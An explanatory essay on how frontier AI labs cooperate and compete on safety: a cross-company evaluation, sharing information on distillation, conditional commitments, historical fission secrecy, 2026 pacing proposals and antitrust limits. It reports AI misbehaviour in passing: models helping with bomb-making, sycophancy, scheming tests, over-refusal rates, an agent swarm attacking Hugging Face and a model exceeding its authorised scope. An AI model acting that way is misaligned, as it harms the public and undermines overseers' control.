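In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on the same day in August. Each company used the other's public API and switched off some of its own external filters so that the other could test the model itself.

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) alongside its own Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version of Claude played users and invented situations, including some in which the model being tested controlled a company's systems. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations, usually without being told which model it was judging. The misuse scores are averages over about 1,000 conversations of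 32 turns and 250 longer ones.

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. Under permissive instructions, they gave detailed help with making bombs and planning attacks on sporting events, often after a simple request. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better on most tests, though it refused too much in about 4% of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree, flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. The report's summary ranks o4-mini with o3, but a later passage puts it among the weaker models on misuse.

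OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were the best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On difficult factual questions, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which avoided many false statements but made them less useful. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of bad behaviour, while Opus 4 did worse when allowed to reason first.

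Both companies warned against using the results to rank the models. Each knew its own models better, and some of OpenAI's tests reused attacks its testers had developed against OpenAI's models, which probably made Claude look stronger. Anthropic could not use tests that required reading OpenAI's private reasoning text, and its tools did not work with o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time.

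The most important limit is that all the models were already on sale, so a bad result could embarrass a company but couldn't stop a release. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared. Still, Anthropic published a report in which a competitor's model often matched or beat its own, and OpenAI published one that credited Claude with the best results on several tests. The exercise was a real mutual agreement, the fourth step on the ladder of cooperation, on a small and fairly safe subject. The companies called it a pilot, and a single pilot isn't enough to establish a norm.

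### Sharing information about distillation

Distillation is an ordinary research technique that labs use to make smaller versions of their own models. Early in 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of using it to copy American models. Toner reports that Anthropic had traced more than 16 million interactions, through over 24,000 accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The three labs were sharing information through the Forum to detect such campaigns, according to a Bloomberg report that Hindustan Times carried in April as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

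AI labs have a good technical reason to share information about suspicious accounts. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which accuses six Chinese developers and describes how they spread their requests over several American labs, cloud companies and resellers so that no single company would see the whole pattern. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each see a thousand slightly odd accounts, they may need to compare their records to recognise that the accounts belong to one customer.

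Sharing won't catch everything. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that a developer can also buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to stop than a direct attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, first observed in July 2026, that manipulated the company's models into revealing their private reasoning.

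The companies say distillation is a safety problem because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. Most Chinese labs also publish their models' weights, so anyone can download the copy and nobody can withdraw it. The danger grows with the capability of the model being copied. In 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring its basic security standard to cover distillation, because the models under that standard were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. The agencies now accuse Moonshot of extracting large amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, a far stronger model.

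The commercial motive is easier to document. US officials estimate that distillation costs American labs billions of dollars in profit a year, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. The labs' rules also suggest a commercial motive. Toner explains that companies generally accept distillation by outside researchers unless it produces a commercial competitor. A rule written mainly for safety would depend on whether the copy could help somebody make a weapon, regardless of who was selling it.

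It is also unclear how much Chinese labs gain from distillation. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the labs' development, while Toner thinks it is unlikely to be even the main reason they keep up. Some of the agencies' dates also conflict with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Later versions of V3 might explain part of this discrepancy.

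The sharing probably serves both purposes, with profit as the stronger motive so far. It requires little of the members and hurts competitors outside the group, and uncertainty about competition law was still limiting it in April. Sharing would be better evidence of a safety norm if the labs did it as readily when a warning exposed a fault in the sender's own product and hurt no outside competitor. The people and procedures that catch distillation could also pass on warnings about weapons or runaway agents, so the sharing may become more valuable than it is now.

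### The race to the top

Dario Amodei believes that one company can raise its rivals' standards without any agreement, a process he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

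Suppose Anthropic publishes its safety tests and a competitor doesn't. Ten good researchers choose Anthropic and say the tests are why. Publishing might hurt the competitor less than losing the next ten, so it copies the practice out of self-interest. Anthropic then needs a new practice to stand out, which raises the standard again.

Amodei is not a neutral source on his own company's influence, but a competitor has provided some evidence of it. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel those in Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria for choosing which risks to track. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's safety measure that works better than its own, if it can do so at a similar cost, but it has not promised to delay a model to do this. That limit suggests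 that practices are likely to spread if outsiders can see them and if adopting them doesn't make a company fall behind its rivals.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to lead by example, which pushes its rivals to speed up even as they copy its safety practices. If those practices are still far from adequate, as he believes, the harm from a faster race outweighs the benefit of spreading them. He also doubts that recruits are a reliable signal, because somebody who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of. Another company may therefore overestimate how much the practice mattered.

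Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", and that a company can still pull others upwards from behind, though less strongly. He and Mowshowitz therefore disagree about how much extra influence first place brings and how much more it speeds up the field, and nobody has measured either. Mowshowitz's point seems strongest for practices like publishing test results, which a company in second place could start just as easily. It is weaker for costly practices, such as holding back a finished model, because rivals will find it easier to dismiss a second-place company that had little to lose.

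### Promises that depend on rivals

Norms can also erode without anyone breaking a promise, because some promises allow exceptions when a rival is careless. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause soon after OpenAI published it. OpenAI has since written a separate framework for Californian and European law, but says in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

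Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the danger from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Version 3.0, of February 2026, replaced this with company plans and some commitments that depend on competitors. For example, when Anthropic is ahead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for the model's safety, but this commitment lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The July version still has an appendix of commitments about competitors.

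| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Keep the required safeguards | Follow the company's own plans, with no general promise to pause |
| What the company must establish about rivals | One has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | None will soon have a highly capable model, or all that have one can show that it is safe |
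| What follows | OpenAI may lower its safeguards for that type of danger | Anthropic will delay as long as needed to make its safety case or match its rivals |
| Conditions | Announce the change, add no meaningful overall risk, and stay "more protective" than the rival | The promise to delay ends if the lead disappears |
| If the evidence is unclear | The safeguards stay | The promise to delay does not apply |

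The last row shows the most important difference. Rivals rarely know much about each other's unreleased models, so the evidence will often be unclear. Without proof, OpenAI cannot relax its safeguards, but Anthropic does not have to wait. One secretive competitor is enough to free Anthropic from its promise to match careful rivals, even if that competitor is careful too. OpenAI's clause is stricter on paper, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

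### One defection among three firms

Suppose firms A, B and C each test a new model for 12 weeks, which leaves each model with a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A and B have promised to keep testing for 12 weeks unless a rival tests for less time, and in that case to still test for longer than the rival. C then cuts its testing to two weeks, which raises its model's chance of causing a disaster to 6%. A and B each cut their testing to three weeks, which raises the chance for each of their models to 4%.

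| | A | B | C | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test for 12 weeks | 1% | 1% | 1% | 3.0% |
| C cuts to two weeks | 1% | 1% | 6% | 7.9% |
| A and B cut to three weeks | 4% | 4% | 6% | 13.4% |

A and B have kept their promises and are still more careful than C, but their response to C's defection has added slightly more danger than the defection itself. If C later returns to 12 weeks, A and B may each wait for the other to follow.

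OpenAI's condition about overall risk should block this, since a cut by A alone would raise the total from 7.9% to 10.7%. But the condition covers both misuse and loss of control, and the effect of relaxing safeguards differs between them. If C's model already gives anyone the help a terrorist might ask for, A's safeguards against such requests no longer prevent much, and relaxing them does little further harm. With loss of control, each careless firm adds a new danger that a model will escape, so C's behaviour doesn't justify A relaxing its safeguards.

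Anthropic defends its change with the opposite example, in which A and B stop while C carries on. C would take their customers, and the least careful firm "would set the pace". A and B might also lose the means to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives a further reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive measures or a pause.

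Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if others made none. He accepts that the company let people believe its commitments were more binding than they were. One commenter on the post noted that an earlier description of such policies said developers would delay "if needed", and thought it strange to infer an unstated exception for when rivals continue.

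The defence is partly reasonable. A promise that no company could realistically keep is worth little, and in economic theory conditional cooperation sustains restraint in repeated games. But in those games the threat to stop cooperating works because it hurts the defector. C may not mind if A and B test less, particularly if it thinks the danger is exaggerated. Anthropic also gave up the unconditional promise before the situation it feared had arisen. It acknowledged in February 2026 that no careful developer had yet paused and been overtaken by careless ones.

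### The physicists who tried to keep fission secret

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939, soon after German chemists reported that uranium atoms could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb would be possible. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Nazi Germany would build one. In February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists might withhold their results on these neutrons.

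Enrico Fermi, at Columbia University, disliked secrecy, but Szilard and others persuaded him to accept it. In March the Columbia physicists sent their findings to the journal *Physical Review* and asked it to delay publication. In Britain, Patrick Blackett was willing to help and expected British journals to cooperate. The historian Spencer Weart tells the story in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976).

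Joliot-Curie refused. His group had already published evidence of the neutrons in *Nature* on 18 March. When a formal proposal reached him at the end of the month, he called it reasonable but too late, because the American press had heard about related work by a team in Washington. He also believed in open science, and his group wanted credit for its discoveries. The Columbia physicists then published as well. On 22 April the French group estimated in *Nature* that each split released about 3.5 neutrons, and physicists in Germany and Britain soon alerted their governments.

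So a single refusal was enough to release everyone else from the arrangement, much as in the example of the three firms. This could happen without anyone being reckless, because Joliot-Curie could point to the Washington team, which had never joined, and Fermi could point to Joliot-Curie. Scientists who took part also risked losing credit for a discovery, and the arrangement had no way to compensate them.

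Secrecy held better from 1940, after the war had begun. Joliot-Curie himself had put his group's work on chain reactions in a sealed envelope at the French Academy of Sciences in October 1939. In June 1940 two Americans still published the discovery of neptunium, a step towards plutonium, a bomb material, and British physicists protested. The physicist Gregory Breit then organised a committee, and American journals sent it papers on fission before printing them. Authors could have their papers published after the war with their original submission dates, so they no longer lost credit by waiting. Government money and military secrecy rules later made the restriction compulsory for most of those involved.

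Secrecy about fission research may have hindered Germany's nuclear programme. Fermi reluctantly withheld a 1940 measurement suggesting that pure graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured impure graphite, got a worse result and relied on scarce heavy water instead, although historians disagree about how decisive this error was. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

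AI labs have no equivalent of Breit's committee. They publish much of their research on their own websites and release products without asking an editor, so no single body could hold back dangerous results from all of them. A similar arrangement would also have to make up for what labs lose by delaying. The journals protected scientists' credit by preserving the date of a discovery, but a lab could also lose customers, which would be much harder to make up for.

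## The 2026 attempt to agree on a slower pace

Unlike the physicists of 1939, who tried to hold back their results by private letter, people at the leading AI groups argued publicly in 2026 for slowing AI itself, and their chief executives joined in. They first asked for ways to slow down and later proposed specific limits. OpenAI and Anthropic also delayed some of their own work, but by early December no two groups had announced an agreement on a pace.

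### A request from employees

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. They argued that the world may need to buy time, that competition stops each company and country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow them all down together.

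The signatories were unusually senior and included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. But they signed as employees, which didn't commit their companies to anything.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps "establish common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in a stag hunt, where a company holds back only if it expects its rivals to do the same. A worried researcher at OpenAI could now see that Meta's chief scientist was worried too. But signing required no sacrifice, and a company that meant to race could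 also have let its staff sign, so the statement ranks as talk on the ladder of cooperation.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

On 12 September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) turned this general wish into a plan. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

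When others proposed a pause in 2023, Amodei thought it made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He thinks today's models can teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two of research before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three stages:

1. Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access to its models and training processes.
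2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who would also make it easier to check any later promise about pace. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support.

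The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis soon expressed support. Altman also committed OpenAI to letting in independent evaluators. Both companies had now made the same public promise, but neither had made it conditional on the other's.

ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own. His position is coherent, since a company can hold back an unsafe model without wanting a common pace. But it doesn't address the worry of the July signatories, including his own chief scientist, about what happens when holding back alone puts a company at too great a disadvantage.

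A few days after the essay, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said at a briefing in Washington that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on AI safety for several weeks, so the talks must have begun before Amodei published his plan. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that Lehane compared this work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. The word "agree" in the headline is too strong, because Lehane is not known to have announced a joint decision. Nor is he known to have given an agenda, so the three may have discussed a common pace or only how to test models. The standards body they now want to launch may have grown out of these talks.

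The US and Chinese governments, which matter most to the last stage of Amodei's plan, reacted coldly. Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei later welcomed a much smaller step, a hotline for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to set up.

### Two proposals on the same day

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, and Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. The two texts argue for different kinds of limits, both of which would apply to every frontier developer.

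| | Amodei (Anthropic) | Altman and Brockman (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| What to limit | How soon a company may use a new model to build the next one | How capable AI may become relative to people |
| How to measure it | Days of waiting | Perplexity, alongside other tests |
| When a company may go further | After the waiting period, which an agency could extend | After showing that its safeguards are sufficient |
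| Who sets the limit | Congress | Shared standards among developers, with society deciding how far AI should eventually go |
| Proposed figure | 60 to 90 days | None yet |

Amodei outlined five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from liability for harm.

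The speed limit is the most concrete of the five. Amodei thinks it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement, which he believes may soon be possible. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the essay, he compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from getting out of control.

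Suppose a lab takes 180 days to build each generation of models. A 90-day wait stretches the cycle to 270 days, which is 50% longer. If AI later cuts the building time to 10 days, the same wait stretches the cycle to 100 days, which is ten times as long. The rule therefore slows a runaway loop much more than it slows ordinary progress. With a 90-day wait, a lab could complete at most four generations a year, however fast its AI worked. The limit depends on how much the lab needs its newest model for research, since it can keep using the previous one while it waits.

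Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which would still allow 26 generations a year. Amodei says the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from critically capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would add only 12 weeks, well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Six of the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the lower half of that range, so the law might be long enough by Amodei's own standard.

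Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI system could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor its models. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called this "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

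The two proposals could work together because each restricts something the other doesn't. A company that kept to Amodei's waiting period could still build AI of any capability, given enough time, and one that kept to OpenAI's limit could approach that limit as fast as it liked.

### Perplexity as a common measure

Pachocki had introduced OpenAI's measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that modern AI's abilities come mainly from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and that later training mostly draws out abilities the model already has. If so, a measure of how well a model predicts text should track how intelligent it is becoming.

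Models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose two models each predict the next three tokens in a file. The percentages show the probability each model assigned to each correct token.

| | First token | Second token | Third token | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 50% | 25% | 50% | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Stronger model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 2.0 |

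Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity as e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the log-perplexity. The log-perplexity here is the average of the natural logarithms of the three probabilities, with the minus sign dropped. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as unsure as somebody choosing between two equally likely tokens.

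On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's newest models are below 0.8. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that came with these seemingly small gains. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, GPT-4 could usefully reason in steps, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

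Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree not to cross certain levels until they reach a milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. His uncertainty is a good reason to stop at some level, but it doesn't help anyone decide which one. He set no first limit and no date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

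He also admits that the measure is a poor way to compare models from different labs. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reproduces his explanation that developers test on different datasets and train on different mixtures of data. A model trained mostly on code will predict code well and may do worse on poetry.

Scores also depend on how a model divides text. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka warns that scores from models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, are generally not directly comparable. Say one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and gives it a probability of 25%, for a log-perplexity of 1.39. Another splits it into "un" and "happy" and gives them 25% and 100%. Both models predicted the whole word equally well, but the second model's average per token is 0.69. Labs could avoid this by measuring per character, but they would still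 need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

OpenAI's test set does not solve this, because it comes from the company's private code. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the proposal. Microsoft's AI chief objected that scores from different labs are not directly comparable.

A limit on perplexity could also miss much of the progress that matters. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason in steps makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's graph, despite almost three years of progress between them. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. He adds that OpenAI changed tokenizers during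 that time, so even its own scores may not be fully consistent.

Mowshowitz still thinks the perplexity figures are useful, and he urges Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. Each lab's scores could show whether its own progress was speeding up, even if they weren't comparable with other labs' scores. Anthropic has said that it prefers tests of specific capabilities, but according to Mowshowitz it has not named one that could replace perplexity. Ajeya Cotra of the evaluator METR called perplexity a natural measure for many possible pacing agreements. Publishing did have a downside for OpenAI, because competitors now know more about its progress.

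### What each company did alone

Most of the actual restraint in 2026 came from companies acting separately.

| Act | Who did it | Step on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Promising to admit embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Public promises |
| Pausing training and evaluation of the most capable models, September | OpenAI | None; it acted on its own |
| Shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | None; it acted on its own |
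| Publishing perplexity scores and proposing common limits, November | OpenAI | Talk, with an offer to agree |
| Delaying the next model's pretraining | Anthropic | None at first; later a public promise |
| Waiting 14 days before using new models for capability research | Anthropic | Public promise |
| Pausing general releases of new frontier models | Anthropic | Public promise |
| Talks on safety | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Talk |

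OpenAI's September pause followed incidents with its own agents. Altman and Brockman say it came "at a real competitive cost". The same month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This was a clear case of a company withholding a product for safety, but it did not stop development for long. OpenAI's perplexity graph includes GPT-6.2 and a still better internal model.

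Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but put this off until January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if the work was not ready. He also paused general releases of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse.

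Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. So Anthropic decided on the delay at least five weeks before Amodei announced it, and it can't have been a reply to Pachocki's proposal. The delay also didn't affect current sales, since Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before it listed.

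Both companies held something back within about two months. Each gave reasons that concerned its own models, not its rival's behaviour, so this may only resemble the second step on the ladder, acting alike without agreeing. Anthropic's behaviour did change in one respect, since it had offered to slow down if the whole industry did and then slowed one model without waiting for anyone.

The joint efforts are the three-way talks, the planned standards body and the regular meetings promised in the White House Accord. None of them has produced a limit on speed or capability. Competition law is one obstacle. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreed slowdown could count as competitors restricting output.

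### What an outsider could check

Model releases are public, so outsiders can check a pause in releases fairly well if the company says in advance which models the pause covers. But they can't see when pretraining starts. As Tech Trenches notes, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and only Anthropic decides when the security work is good enough. The prospectus provides some indirect evidence, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Tech Trenches therefore believes that Anthropic did postpone something, though not necessarily by as much as it claims.

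The 14-day rule is harder to check. It forbids research that would make future models more capable but exempts work on safety, security and alignment, and Anthropic itself decides which category a project belongs to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, could belong to either.

An embedded evaluator with access to training records and staff could check the dates and question such classifications. But Mowshowitz reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full employee-like access it promised. He blames trade secrets, which make this access expensive and awkward even for a company with nothing else to hide.

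OpenAI's perplexity scores have a similar weakness, because outsiders don't have the private code behind them. Competitors may not know much more than the public does. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

Anthropic's share price is only weak evidence of how much the company gave up. It rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise doesn't show that investors approved of the delay, but they evidently didn't treat it as a serious loss.

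### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said its lobbying was damaging startups. He made this charge before the pacing proposals appeared, but critics soon applied it to them.

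The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that large companies can afford heavy regulation that new competitors can't. It also questions whether the evaluators are independent. Anthropic is reportedly paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, and METR has received money from a charity co-founded by Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, adds that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

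Amodei replied to Sacks in 2025 that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. Anthropic has also proposed exempting small companies. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and also meet a size threshold, such as generating over $500 million from AI. A startup that builds products on Claude would fall well below both thresholds.

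This answers Sacks's point about ordinary startups better than it answers the fear of a cartel. A young lab catching up with Anthropic could cross the threshold while it still had few lawyers and little cash. The American Conservative also suggests that developers who publish their models' weights may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic.

Some details of the proposals don't favour the leader. Anthropic's waiting period applies to models that "advance the frontier". If Congress used the same wording, the rule would mostly restrict whichever company was ahead. OpenAI's ceiling would stop the leader first and let others catch up. A company interested only in protecting its position would be more likely to support a broad licence requirement that was expensive for newcomers to meet than either of these rules, and to ask in return for immunity from lawsuits, which Amodei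 opposes. An equal wait for every lab would be more suspicious, because it could preserve the current ranking.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a scholar of technology and politics, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the head of a company that is winning the race decide how everybody should run it. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and would change if they got in its way.

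Karpf is particularly sceptical about evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects AI evaluators who earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn to apply for jobs at the company, while any who earn as much will probably be paid by somebody with a stake in the industry. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

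Amodei's position is closer to Karpf's than the essay suggests. In September he had already called regulation of all the US frontier companies the most effective way to pace them, and in November he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". Both men want evaluators backed by law. They disagree about how much influence the companies should have over that law, and about voluntary measures in the meantime. Karpf thinks monitoring doesn't work without government enforcement. An evaluator whom Anthropic can dismiss is a weak check, but one who reports publicly before being dismissed could still give rivals and legislators information they would otherwise lack.

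### The fear that others would overtake

A company that slows down also has to worry about rivals that don't. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, even though Hassabis had supported Amodei's essay. Google broke no promise, because it had never agreed to a pace, but the releases show how little rivals may learn about a company's plans from its chief executive's approval.

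Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of it. If a 90-day wait delayed every generation by its full length, two to four generations would use up the whole lead. The real loss should be smaller, because a lab can keep working with its older models during the wait, and Chinese developers who copy American models would also get the newest ones later.

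For this reason Amodei combines pacing with stricter export controls on chips, and supports three bills on the subject. He rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead leaves more room to slow down than Amodei admits. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if China and every other relevant party joined it. If Amodei would still refuse, the fear of being overtaken isn't his main reason for wanting to continue.

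## Where safety cooperation ends and an unlawful agreement begins

A company that fears being overtaken might slow down if its rivals promised to do the same. But in the United States, competitors who exchange such promises may be breaking the law, even if their motives are good. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they made such an agreement.

### What counts as an agreement

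Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce" (quoted in Business Law Today's *Recent Developments in Antitrust Litigation 2025*). Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would outlaw most business contracts. For example, a café that promises to buy all its coffee from one roaster restrains its trade with other roasters. Anyone who sues must prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained competition unreasonably.

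An unlawful agreement doesn't have to be in writing, and courts often have to infer one from how the companies behaved. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement from the distributors' matching responses, although nobody could show that they had discussed it. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court dismissed a suit against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories, because each might well have chosen to do so on its own.

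Companies can lawfully act alike if they haven't agreed to, and a mutual promise is an agreement. A public promise usually isn't one, but it can be an invitation to collude. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, which printed advertising inserts for newspapers, told investors on a conference call that his company would stop undercutting its only rival if the rival did the same. The FTC accused Valassis of inviting collusion, and the company settled. The agency acted under a different statute from the one that bans anticompetitive agreements, and private customers can't sue under it.

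### Which agreements courts condemn outright

Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal in themselves, or "per se". These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or limit output. The companies can't defend themselves by showing that the price was fair or that nobody was harmed.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive arrangement would have brought the same benefit. Courts also apply this test to a restriction that is a necessary part of a useful joint project.

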